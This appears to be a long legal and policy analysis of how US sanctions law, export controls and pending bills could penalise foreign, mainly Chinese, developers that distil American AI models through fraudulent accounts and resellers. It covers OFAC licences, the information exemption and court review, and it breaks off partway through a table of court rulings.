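OFAC can issue licences for transactions that sanctions would otherwise ban. A general licence lets anyone carry out a certain kind of transaction, such as finishing an existing contract, while a specific licence covers one applicant. A sanctioned company can also ask OFAC to remove it from the sanctions list, and the Treasury says the purpose of sanctions is to change behaviour rather than to punish. A Chinese AI start-up with few American assets would probably suffer less from having them frozen than from losing access to dollars and from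 foreign banks' caution about dealing with it. Most international dollar payments pass through an American bank, and foreign banks don't want trouble with OFAC.

### The cyber sanctions order

President Obama issued Executive Order 13694 in April 2015 to punish foreign hackers. Biden rewrote its criteria days before leaving office, in the White House's *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). In June 2025, the Federal Register's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), issued by Trump, kept the new criteria but limited them to foreign persons. The limit probably changed nothing, because the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* found no case of cyber sanctions against an American. Trump renewed the national emergency on which the order rests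 in March 2026.

The most useful criterion for distillation covers "cyber-enabled activities" from abroad that cause a misappropriation of "intellectual property, proprietary or business confidential information" for commercial advantage. The Treasury must also find that the activities have materially contributed to a threat to US security, foreign policy or economic health, or are reasonably likely to result in one. The 2015 version required both the threat and the misappropriation to be significant, and it covered trade secrets rather than the wider class of confidential information. The Treasury can therefore now sanction a distiller without deciding whether a model's answers are trade secrets.

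The Treasury still has to identify what the distiller misappropriated. As in a trade-secret lawsuit, that is easier for hidden reasoning than for ordinary answers. But the order also covers misappropriation of "funds or economic resources", and the Treasury could argue that a distiller who used stolen cards took the provider's computing power. Its case would be much weaker against a start-up that paid the full price under its own name and then broke a no-training clause.

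The order can also apply to people and companies that never queried a model themselves. A foreign company can be sanctioned if, for commercial gain, it uses information it knows was misappropriated. This might cover SenseTime's alleged purchase of Claude transcripts, if the Treasury could show that SenseTime knew they were misappropriated. Transfer stations could be sanctioned for giving material support, and senior executives of a sanctioned company could be too, simply for holding their posts. None of these criteria requires the Chinese government to be involved.

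The Treasury has used the order against Chinese targets before. In March 2025 it sanctioned the Shanghai data broker Zhou Shuai and his company for acquiring and selling data from sensitive American networks, including those of defence contractors, according to Akin Gump's *New Updates for 07-Mar-2025* (2025). Asking a chatbot questions under a false name is very different conduct. Biden (2025), in *House Document 119-13*, justified the new criteria to Congress by pointing to ransomware, intrusions, sanctions evasion and unauthorised access to critical infrastructure. A sanctioned developer would argue that the Treasury had applied an order about hacking too broadly. But the order's wording is broad, so the Treasury would probably have the better argument against a large campaign that relied on fraud.

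### The 2022 trade-secret sanctions act

The second route comes from the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which Biden signed in January 2023. The act requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year on foreigners who have "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to US persons. The theft must have happened after the act became law and must have contributed to a significant threat to the United States, or be reasonably likely to result in one.

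"Knowingly" includes cases where the person should have known, so a developer could not avoid sanctions by never asking a reseller where its transcripts came from. The act uses the definition of a trade secret in federal criminal law, so it applies much more clearly to a company that extracted hidden reasoning than to one that collected ordinary answers. Still, the government would not have to persuade a court before acting.

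Once the report identifies a company, the president must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions, but an asset freeze does not have to be one of them. The president could instead add the company to the Entity List, ban American investment in it, limit its loans from American banks, ban federal purchases from it and refuse export-credit support. Those five sanctions would barely affect American users of the company's models.

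The president has less choice over individuals. The president must freeze the property of those identified under the act, including the offending company's chief executive and directors, and bar them from entering the country. If a sanctioned founder owned most of a developer, OFAC's ownership rule would probably block the developer as well, even if the president had chosen milder sanctions for it. The president can avoid this with a waiver in the national interest. The act expires in January 2030.

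The government first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian network that traded in stolen American hacking tools. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* notes that the Treasury sanctioned members of the network under the cyber order at the same time. Officials could use both the act and the order in a distillation case, so that the sanctions would remain in force if one legal basis failed.

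In October the State Department used the act in an AI case, sanctioning Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, founded by the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, and four companies connected to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the department found MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing and complained that it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

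OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists five sanctions on each of three of the MiraclePlus funds and companies: an asset freeze, a limit on loans, and bans on foreign exchange, bank transfers and significant American investment. OFAC put them on a separate list from most blocked parties, so a business that checks only the main list could miss them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that a general licence allows certain transactions to be wound down until 19 January 2027.

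The case makes the act a more credible threat against AI companies and their investors. But it followed Ding's conviction for stealing Google's files, whereas a distillation case would involve no stolen files, and no one has yet been convicted over distillation. The judge later threw out Ding's economic espionage convictions, a ruling the Justice Department is appealing, and sentenced him to a year in prison. The ruling did not prevent the sanctions, because the act does not require a foreign government to benefit.

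### An order written for distillation

The president could avoid the argument over secrets by issuing a new order. Just Security favours a dedicated sanctions programme, with penalties short of a full freeze. The president would have to declare a new emergency or rely on an existing one, such as the cyber emergency of 2015. The Treasury would need to find only what the order required, for example that a foreign company had used false identities to collect a closed model's answers in bulk and had trained a rival model on them.

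Drafters of an order could borrow from the definition in the Huizenga bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It covers fraudulent credentials and evasion of access controls, but also a mere breach of a no-training clause, which seems too broad a basis for freezing a company's assets. The order could instead require deception and set a minimum volume, so that companies know in advance what would get them sanctioned.

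A new order could also impose a penalty short of freezing assets. A 2021 order bars Americans from trading the securities of certain Chinese defence and surveillance companies but does not freeze their assets. A similar ban for distillers would hurt developers that want American investors without creating problems for American users. A new order would be legally the clearest of the three routes, but also the most openly aimed at China.

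### The exemption for information

Since 1988 the Berman Amendment has barred presidents from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. Congress passed it after the government had used embargoes to stop shipments of books and magazines. In 1994 Congress extended it to any "format or medium of transmission" and listed examples, including publications, films, photographs, compact disks, artworks and news wire feeds. Congress made exceptions for some controlled exports and for espionage, but these rarely help the government stop an import.

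The Treasury's regulations limit the exemption to material that is "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place. An American may import a finished Iranian film but may not commission one. In 2011 a federal appeals court accepted this limit when it upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had supplied software and technical advice to Iranian buyers.

The main test came in August 2020, when Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese apps, TikTok and WeChat. The Commerce Department banned American app stores from carrying them and planned further bans on hosting and other technical services. On 27 September, hours before the TikTok download ban was due to start, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked it. The government argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, not videos. Nichols replied that the videos, photographs and news shared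 on TikTok were informational materials, and that the ban would restrict them at least indirectly. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked the wider restrictions on the same ground, in a lawsuit by three TikTok creators. Nichols did the same in December.

A judge in California had already blocked the WeChat ban because of its users' free-speech claims, so her ruling offers little guidance on the exemption. No appeals court settled the question, because Biden revoked both orders in 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a separate statute to force a sale of TikTok, and the exemption did not apply to it.

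No court has decided whether the exemption covers a model's weights. There is a good case that it does, because weights are a finished file of numbers that a developer publishes to everyone. They therefore meet even the Treasury's test, and the exemption applies regardless of format. But all of the statute's examples are things that people read, watch or listen to. People don't use weights that way, and a judge might see a file of 2.8 trillion parameters as a machine part rather than a publication. The TikTok rulings don't settle the question, because they protected what users posted on the app and left open whether its software was itself informational. The case for coverage is slightly stronger because the word "information" is broad, but a business could not safely rely on the exemption.

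A chatbot's answer is plainly information, but it does not exist until a customer asks for it, so the Treasury could call it a service made to order. That argument worked against Amirnazmi, but courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. The TikTok judges also protected an app even though users would post most of its videos after the ban began. A company that sold access to a Chinese chatbot would therefore have a respectable argument, though a weaker one than a company that distributed published weights.

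Even if read broadly, the exemption would leave most of a blocking order intact. The Treasury could still freeze a developer's bank account, forbid Americans to invest in it and stop American companies from renting it servers. The exemption would also limit a freeze under the 2022 act, because that act blocks property through IEEPA.

### What the tariff ruling changes

In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Trump had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports. The majority said that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, and that none of the nine verbs in the relevant passage refers to raising revenue.

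The ruling poses little threat to asset freezes, since "block" and "prohibit" are among those verbs. The court's examples of what presidents may do under the statute include blocking diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and prohibiting transactions with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. But the ruling does prevent the president from using IEEPA to charge for access. An order could forbid Americans to subscribe to a distiller's chatbot, but it could not put a 30 per cent levy on the subscriptions and use the money to compensate Anthropic.

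Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which a president needs clear permission from Congress for measures of great economic and political importance. Freezing one developer's assets is routine by that standard. An order forbidding every American business to run any Chinese open-weight model would be more open to challenge under the doctrine, although the other three justices in the majority saw no need to apply it. The court also declined to define the outer limits of the president's power over imports.

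### A blocked developer with an American user

Many American companies already depend on Chinese models. In November, two House committee chairmen published an investigation into three of them, the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families, and Anysphere built the main model for its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model.

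Suppose the Treasury blocks an imaginary Chinese developer called Lantern. A software company in Ohio downloaded Lantern's open-weight model last year, trained it further on its own data and now runs it on rented American servers. The company also pays Lantern $2,000 a month for technical support and access to a larger model online. The table assumes OFAC has issued no licence.

| Activity | Probable position | What is unsettled |
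|---|---|---|
| Paying the monthly bill | Illegal; money already due to Lantern goes into a frozen account, and the holder reports it to OFAC | Whether a one-off fee for a finished model would be exempt as a purchase of information |
| Getting help from Lantern's engineers | Illegal, even if the help is free | Whether reading their advice on a public forum counts |
| Using Lantern's larger model online | Illegal on the Treasury's reading of the exemption | Whether a court would treat the answers as exempt information |
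| Running the downloaded model on American servers | Probably legal if Lantern plays no part and earns nothing | Whether Lantern still has a legal interest in the copy |
| Hosting Lantern's files on an American website | Risky, because running an account for Lantern is a service to it | Whether the exemption protects distribution of the files |
| Downloading a new version | Risky, even from someone else's website | Whether weights are exempt, and whether a free release is a service from Lantern |

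The downloaded copy matters most to the Ohio company. IEEPA covers the "use" of property in which a foreigner has any interest, and the Treasury counts copyrights and licences as property. If Lantern owns a copyright in the weights, officials could argue that the company deals in Lantern's property whenever it runs the model. The company would answer that Lantern gave the copy away, receives nothing for it and can't take it back. It could also compare itself to an American who owns a novel by a sanctioned writer and doesn't break the law by reading it.

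The Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash offer some guidance. In August 2022 it used the cyber sanctions order to block the service, which hid the origin of cryptocurrency payments using programs that ran on a public network. It soon clarified that Americans could still copy, publish and teach the open-source code, though they couldn't use the service. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that the Treasury could not block the programs that nobody could change or control, because they were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later.

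Lantern can't change or switch off a downloaded copy either, which helps the Ohio company. But nobody had a legal right to control the Tornado Cash programs, whereas a model's developer may keep some rights through its licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, for instance, requires very large commercial users to display the model's name in their products. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, such a user would have to choose between breaking the licence and advertising a sanctioned company for free. It is also unclear how much retraining would turn Lantern's model into the Ohio company's own.

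Because OFAC can punish honest mistakes, many companies would stop using the model before a court settled these questions. OFAC could prevent that with a general licence letting anyone run, modify and host versions published before the sanctions, while still banning payments and support. A temporary licence like the one for MiraclePlus would be much less useful, because three months may be long enough to sell an investment, but a company that has built its main product on a model would have to choose a replacement, retrain it and test everything again.

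### Banning the technology itself

The Commerce Department has a separate power to restrict transactions without freezing anyone's property. In Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, Trump declared an emergency over foreign communications technology and authorised the department to ban or set conditions on American dealings in technology from companies owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary". All developers based in China meet that requirement, but the department must also find an undue risk of sabotage to American systems, a risk of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

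This test concerns the danger of using a product, not how its maker developed it. The department could ban a Chinese chatbot because it sends Americans' conversations to China, whether or not the developer had distilled an American model. It would struggle to ban one for distillation alone. It could argue that a distilled model has dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards, but it would need to test the model to show this, and the developer could respond by adding safeguards without ending its distillation campaign.

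In June 2024 the department used the order to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans. New sales had to stop in July and updates at the end of September, but Americans who kept using software they already had broke no law. The same approach would suit open-weight models, because it would restrict future business with the developer without making existing users lawbreakers. Unlike OFAC, the department usually gives a company a chance to respond before a final ban. It can also regulate a whole class of products, as it did with Chinese and Russian software for internet-connected cars in January 2025. However, the order rests on IEEPA, so a ban on model downloads would face the same argument about information that defeated the TikTok bans.

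### From the Entity List to a full freeze

Just Security's plan uses these powers in order of increasing severity. BIS would first put the responsible developers on the Entity List. If their campaigns continued, the president would impose limited measures under IEEPA, then block the developers completely, and finally sanction resellers and others who helped them. Just Security opposes automatic sanctions because keeping a harsher step in reserve would always give a developer a reason to stop.

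It also accepts that blocking would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing for American companies that use Chinese models. Lantern loses no revenue when the Ohio company stops using its open-weight model, because the model is free, but the Ohio company has to pay for a replacement. The House investigation concluded that the United States lacks open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance. It did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak.

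A freeze would still hurt some developers badly. Alibaba has a lot to lose because it has a global cloud business and shares that trade in New York, but its American shareholders would also suffer, since they could not sell without a licence. A private start-up with mostly Chinese customers and investors could carry on more easily. The penalty would therefore be most likely to work against companies like Alibaba, where it would also disrupt Americans the most.

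There is a good argument for reversing part of the plan and starting with the transfer stations. American businesses don't build products on these resellers of fraudulent Claude accounts, and the resellers' use of stolen cards and false identities fits the cyber order better than anything a developer does with Claude's answers. Some resellers would reopen under other names, but they would have to find new payment companies each time. An investment ban on the developers, or the milder measures in the 2022 act, would avoid most of the harm to American users. If the Treasury chose a full freeze, it could limit the damage by publishing a general licence the same day for existing copies of the developer's models.

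## What Congress has proposed

Existing penalties come from laws about hacking, exports and national emergencies, so officials would have to argue that those laws cover distillation. The Huizenga bill, H.R. 8283, would define the conduct itself. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced it on 15 April 2026. It would order an investigation, create a public list of offenders and require a decision on export restrictions, but let the president decide whether to impose sanctions. Some of its definitions are too broad and others leave gaps. The bill will probably lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

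### What counts as an attack

The bill protects American-owned "closed-source" models, meaning those whose owner keeps the weights private, sets the terms of use and gives access only through an API or another interface it controls. A cloud platform may host the model with the owner's permission, so Claude on Amazon's service would qualify. The bill would not protect GPT-oss-20b, which the September advisory listed against Moonshot, because its weights are public.

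In the text that the U.S. Congress published in April, a "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
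- It breaks a term that specifically forbids using the model's outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

Since one condition is enough, a company can commit an attack just by breaking a no-training clause, without deceiving anyone. The bill sets no minimum volume, so a few dozen answers could qualify. It also gives American developers a lot of influence over who might face sanctions, because a provider can turn permitted conduct into an attack by adding a clause to its terms.

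| Conduct | Would it be a model extraction attack? |
|---|---|
| A start-up in Singapore pays under its own name and trains a small model on the answers, against the provider's terms | Yes, because it broke the no-training clause |
| University researchers in Shanghai train a model on 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 | Yes, if OpenAI's terms forbade it |
| An American company distils a competitor's closed model without permission | Yes, but the bill penalises only foreigners |
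| A developer buys transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude | Probably not, unless it directed the querying |
| A company follows the provider's terms or has its express permission | No |

The bill's definition depends on how someone queried the model, which leaves a serious gap because a company that buys transcripts may not have queried it at all. Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts. The existing cyber sanctions order might cover such a buyer.

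A provider can see the requests but not what the customer does with the answers, so the bill lets officials infer the purpose from "the totality of circumstances". These include the volume, pattern and timing of the requests, a focus on particular skills, coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. This would help officials challenge a developer that claims it was only testing its own product. But a company whose business is testing models may also send 50,000 maths questions through ten accounts in the week a new model appears. If it opened the extra accounts to get around a usage limit, it would have to persuade officials that it was not helping anyone improve a model.

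### Who could face penalties

The bill's penalties would apply to any "entity of concern", defined as foreign people and companies in China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or Russia, companies whose ultimate parent is there, and anyone acting under their direction or control. The State Department could add other countries that are under a US arms embargo.

The definition also covers any foreign person, in any country, who conducts or attempts a model extraction attack. A doctoral student in Munich who trains a small model on Claude's answers could be an entity of concern, although the bill's stated purpose is to stop "foreign adversaries". The State Department is unlikely to pursue the student, but a European start-up seeking American investors would prefer not to rely on the department's restraint. The bill also does not define "United States person", so it is somewhat unclear whether the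 term includes a Chinese researcher living in Boston or a Delaware company owned by a Chinese developer.

The bill's term for a transfer station is a "fraudulent account network provider", meaning a foreign entity that knowingly and intentionally supplies accounts that give entities of concern access to American closed models despite location restrictions. Almost everyone in China counts as an entity of concern, so a Taobao shop that sells Claude access to students would qualify even if none of the students ever trained a model.

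An independent reseller in Singapore would be harder to penalise, because the first assessment covers only account providers that are entities of concern. If the reseller has no Chinese parent and takes no orders from a Chinese company, it counts as an entity of concern only if officials treat forwarding the requests as conducting an attack. The later assessments cover account providers generally, so the reseller could be considered for the Entity List, but the bill's sanctions apply only to entities of concern. The student in Munich could therefore face sanctions that a large reseller might escape. Congress could fix this by adding people who knowingly facilitate attacks to the definition of an entity of concern.

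Under an exception for free expression, a service does not count as an account provider merely because it creates or transmits location information so that people in countries such as China can use the internet freely. This should protect a virtual private network (VPN), which makes its users appear to be somewhere else. It would not clearly protect a German charity that gave working ChatGPT accounts to Chinese journalists, because the charity would be supplying accounts as well as hiding locations.

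### The assessment and the reporting channel

Under the April text, the State Department would lead an assessment with the other members of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, through which Commerce, State, Defense and Energy settle disputes over export licences. They would have to identify the attackers, the account providers and any foreign government agencies that materially helped them. They would also have to count attempted attacks over the previous two calendar years where possible, compare detection methods, and set out a strategy for getting allies to help. The FBI and CISA, which helped write the September advisory, do not sit on the committee.

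Just Security sees much of the bill's value in this work. It acknowledges that public evidence does not show how much any particular Chinese developer relies on distillation, and it expects the assessment to provide findings on this. But the bill calls for the economic and national security consequences of successful attacks and does not require those findings. The agencies could discuss the consequences without estimating how much answers from American models improved any one Chinese model.

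The bill would have the Commerce Department set up a channel through which model owners could report attacks and resellers "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially". Only owners could use it, not the cloud platforms and routing services that carry much of the traffic. The bill gives owners no immunity from lawsuits and no antitrust exemption. A company that reported to Commerce electronically might also lose the immunity that the 2015 information-sharing law gives for reports through Homeland Security's system.

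The April text also does not require Commerce to tell the companies anything in return. Just Security presumes that information would flow both ways in practice. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a cost estimate of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, describes a requirement that Commerce share threat information with model owners. That requirement would write part of the White House's April promise into law. But Huizenga's June version, like the April text, provides only for companies to report to Commerce.

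The budget office expects the extra work to require the equivalent of five full-time employees and cost $35 million through 2031. Five people could probably run the platforms and compile reports, but they could not trace thousands of false accounts to particular developers, so the assessment would depend on how much the intelligence agencies and American AI companies already knew.

### The public list

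The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of people and entities that conducted or directed attacks in the past year. The department would need a model owner's express permission to disclose confidential information the owner provided. Banks and cloud platforms would probably treat a listing as a warning that penalties might follow, although the listing itself would not bar anyone from doing business with those named.

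Under the one-year limit, a company that stopped early enough could avoid the list, which is a useful incentive to stop. However, a slow investigation could also keep a company off the list. If the department compiled the list on 30 June 2027 and counted back twelve months, the July 2026 activity that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu would fall just inside the limit. The campaigns that the September advisory attributed to MiniMax and StepFun would be too old, so listing those companies would require evidence of later campaigns.

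The department could publish the list for up to five years. The bill includes no procedure for a company to see the evidence, correct a mistake or ask to be removed.

### The timetable

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, its deadlines would fall as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of attackers and account providers | 180 days | 30 June 2027 |
| Report to Congress, with a classified annex if necessary | 210 days | 30 July 2027 |
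| Public guidance on detecting and preventing attacks | 210 days | 30 July 2027 |
| Decision on adding companies to the Entity List | 210 days | 30 July 2027 |
| Updated reports to Congress | Annually for three years | 2028 to 2030 |
| Confidential reporting channel | No deadline | None |
| Sanctions | Optional, no deadline | None |

Six months is reasonable for assessing companies that the government has already named. But the reporting channel has no deadline, even though it could help companies while a campaign is still running, and the guidance has one, even though it will quickly go out of date.

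### The Entity List vote

The committee that controls the Entity List would have to decide by majority vote whether to add the companies responsible for attacks. It would also consider their affiliates, using a 50 per cent ownership test like the one in BIS's suspended affiliates rule.

Under the bill's wording, the vote covers only entities identified under the routine assessments that follow the first one. Just Security describes it more broadly, as covering entities identified through the assessment process. If the agencies finished the first assessment on 30 June and the vote was due on 30 July, the required vote would cover only entities they identified in those 30 days. It would include a developer that officials first identified on 15 July, but not one that the first assessment had accused of two years of distillation. The bill doesn't require another vote for a company that officials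 identify in October.

The sanctions clause, by contrast, covers entities from both the first assessment and the later ones, so the president could freeze all the assets of a developer whose export status the committee did not have to consider. This difference is more likely to come from a faulty cross-reference than from a decision to give companies a chance to stop before the vote, since it would make little sense to give them that chance and still leave them open to the harsher penalty for the same past conduct. The bill has other drafting problems. For example, the sanctions clause makes an exception for admitting certain foreigners to the United States, although the bill contains no entry ban.

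The bill is supposed to force a decision that officials have been putting off, but it would not do so for the best-known campaigns. BIS could still list the companies from the first assessment under its existing powers, and the agencies could leave more time for new findings by finishing early.

In the same April session, the committee approved a separate bill, H.R. 8169, to speed up decisions on proposed changes to the Entity List. The vote was 44 to 0, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The bill is not limited to distillation, so it could help with all the companies that the Huizenga vote would miss.

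### What the sanctions clause would add

The bill would allow, but not require, the president to block an identified entity's property under IEEPA. It does not waive IEEPA's requirement of a declared emergency or its exemption for information, so it would not settle whether Americans could download a blocked developer's model.

The main change would be that officials have to prove the company extracted a closed model's capabilities through one of the three kinds of forbidden querying, rather than prove misappropriation or the theft of a trade secret. Explicit approval from Congress would also make it harder to argue that the president had stretched an old emergency law to cover a new problem. Both changes would help, but the president could make the first one now by executive order.

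The administration could complete every step the April text requires without penalising anyone, but supporters sometimes make the penalties sound more certain. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, first accurately describes attackers as eligible for sanctions, but later claims that the bill "imposes" sanctions that would make attacks cost more than they yield.

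### The June version

On 16 June Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. It keeps the same definitions and deadlines but moves several duties from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

| Duty | April text | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | State | Commerce |
| Public list of attackers | State | Commerce |
| Adding countries of concern | State | Commerce |
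| Report, guidance and reporting channel | Commerce | Commerce |
| Sanctions | President, through the secretary of state | President |

The June arrangement is more sensible because it puts one department in charge, so the people who receive the companies' evidence would also draw conclusions from it. In April's version, State would have identified the attackers, while Commerce consulted the victims, wrote the report and carried out every later assessment. The new sanctions clause would let the president delegate the work to the Treasury, which already runs most asset freezes.

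One disadvantage is that Commerce would also lead the strategy for working with allies, which is normally the State Department's job. The June version fixes none of the larger problems. Breaching a no-training clause is still enough to count as an attack, the Munich student is still an entity of concern, and the Entity List vote still leaves out the companies from the first assessment.

### The burden on American companies

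Industry groups object that the bill would create heavy compliance work for cloud providers. The bill does not directly order providers to check their customers, but its penalties would in effect require American platforms to find out which customers belonged to a listed or blocked developer.

Just Security, which supports the bill, accepts these concerns as legitimate. It wants officials to license transactions that do little harm and to allow time to wind down existing business. FDD Action is less concerned, and argues that the bill does not restrict legitimate research because it distinguishes authorised distillation from attacks. That argument addresses the objection about researchers who have permission, but not the one about cloud platforms having to investigate who owns their customers.

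The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to cost private companies well below $214 million a year, the level at which budget law treats a federal mandate as expensive. It assumes that the penalties would affect only a small number of people or companies. This is plausible for private start-ups such as Moonshot, but Alibaba has so many subsidiaries that penalising it alone could create a lot of work. The estimate also includes income lost because of the bill's legal restrictions, but may miss income lost when cautious companies turn away business that the bill would still allow.

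The cloud providers' complaint is therefore more convincing against broad penalties on Alibaba than against the whole bill, because the assessment, guidance and reporting channel would place little burden on them. Congress could reduce that burden further by letting cloud platforms use the confidential channel and by requiring officials to publicly name the affiliates they intend to cover.

### Whether the bill will become law

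On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted an amendment by Huizenga and approved the bill by 43 votes to 0. The next day Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the White House memorandum as complementing Congress's work. He promised to keep working on legislation to restrict distillation, according to the select committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. No separate vote by the full House had been reported by early December.

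The defence bill offered a faster route, because Congress passes one every year and members attach smaller bills to it. But the House does not seem to have adopted Huizenga's amendment. It is missing from the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of more than 300 amendments for the floor debate, where Huizenga's only entry concerns sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. The list skips number 43, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The House passed the defence bill in July, mostly along party lines, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

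Negotiators from both chambers can still add measures to the final text, which Eastland reported on 4 December was due within days. She named three China bills that leaders had agreed to include, and the Huizenga bill was not among them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.
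- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or checking inventory.
- The Match Act would tighten limits on equipment for making chips.

These bills would limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, whether or not they distil American models. The bills could still change, since the White House often asks for revisions at this stage. Last year Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop another chip bill from the defence package.

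If the final text leaves out the Huizenga bill, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that Democrats will then control the committees in both chambers. That would not necessarily end the proposal, because no Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee voted against it in April. Starting over would also give the sponsors a chance to fix the definitions and the Entity List vote.

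### Voluntary standards

Republican Pat Harrigan and Democrat George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October. The bill would help companies defend themselves against distillation but contains no penalties. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with industry to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing one. One of the sponsors said that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

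A technical definition from NIST could be more useful than the Huizenga bill's if it separated large, disguised campaigns from ordinary breaches of contract. NIST would also consult more widely. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the NIST bill covers model developers and companies that provide substantial computing infrastructure or technical services for AI, which should include the large cloud platforms. It excludes companies with headquarters or parents in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba.

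The bill would require NIST to begin talking to industry within 180 days and to publish the standards within a year of establishing them. But it sets no date for establishing them, so NIST could comply and still publish nothing for years. The bill went to the House Science Committee, and it too will lapse if it doesn't pass by 3 January.

### Chinese models in government systems

Other members of Congress want to restrict the use of Chinese models regardless of how they were trained. The two House committee chairmen who investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere in November urged limits on Chinese models in government systems. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October. It would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI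 Reviews, CISA Resources* reports.

The government has a better security case for controlling its own systems than for telling every American business which models to use. But software suppliers would need to know when a product still "relies on" a Chinese model, especially if an American company has retrained it on its own data. The ban would also be a weak penalty for distillation, because a developer that stopped distilling would remain banned.

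## How a penalised company could challenge the decision in court

A Chinese developer penalised for distillation could sue in a US court, but its chances would depend heavily on which agency had acted. Judges check the evidence behind sanctions and behind the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though they defer to the government on national security. They barely check the evidence behind Entity List decisions.

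### What a court will review

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires courts to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. An agency can lose if it misread its evidence or failed to explain how the evidence led to its conclusion. But the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts nearly all export-control decisions from this test, including Entity List decisions. ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, called an earlier version of this exemption unnecessary in 1991 and recommended repealing it.

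The exemption decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. BIS had listed Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, for using forced labour. Changji denied it and argued that BIS had exceeded its authority, because the clause that creates the list mentions weapons, terrorism and similar threats but not human rights. The court replied that another clause lets the department take "any other action" needed to carry out the statute. To win without the APA, a company has to show that the agency plainly broke a clear and mandatory command. The court compared such an attempt to a "Hail Mary pass" in American football. It also refused to consider whether BIS had "specific and articulable facts" against Changji, although BIS's own rules require them.

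A developer listed for distillation would have the same problem. It could prove that BIS had confused it with another company and still lose, unless it also had a constitutional claim. Its main remedy would be to petition the committee that listed it, which can remove a company only by unanimous vote.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) applies to OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. A blocked company can ask a judge to decide whether OFAC explained its decision and had enough evidence that a reasonable person could accept its conclusion. This is a low standard, and judges apply it leniently towards the government when national security is involved. If the president signed an order against a named company, the company could not use the APA to challenge it, because the president is not an "agency", but it could still make constitutional claims.

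### The Pentagon's list

The best recent guide to what judges expect is a series of cases about Chinese military companies. Congress requires the Pentagon to list these companies every year. In 2021, Americans had to sell their shares in listed companies. The current list, known as 1260H after a section of a defence law, mainly bars companies from Pentagon contracts and some other federal money. The Pentagon added Alibaba to the list in June 2026.

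| Company | Ruling | What went wrong for the Pentagon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, phones | March 2021 | It relied on two weak facts and barely explained them | Injunction |
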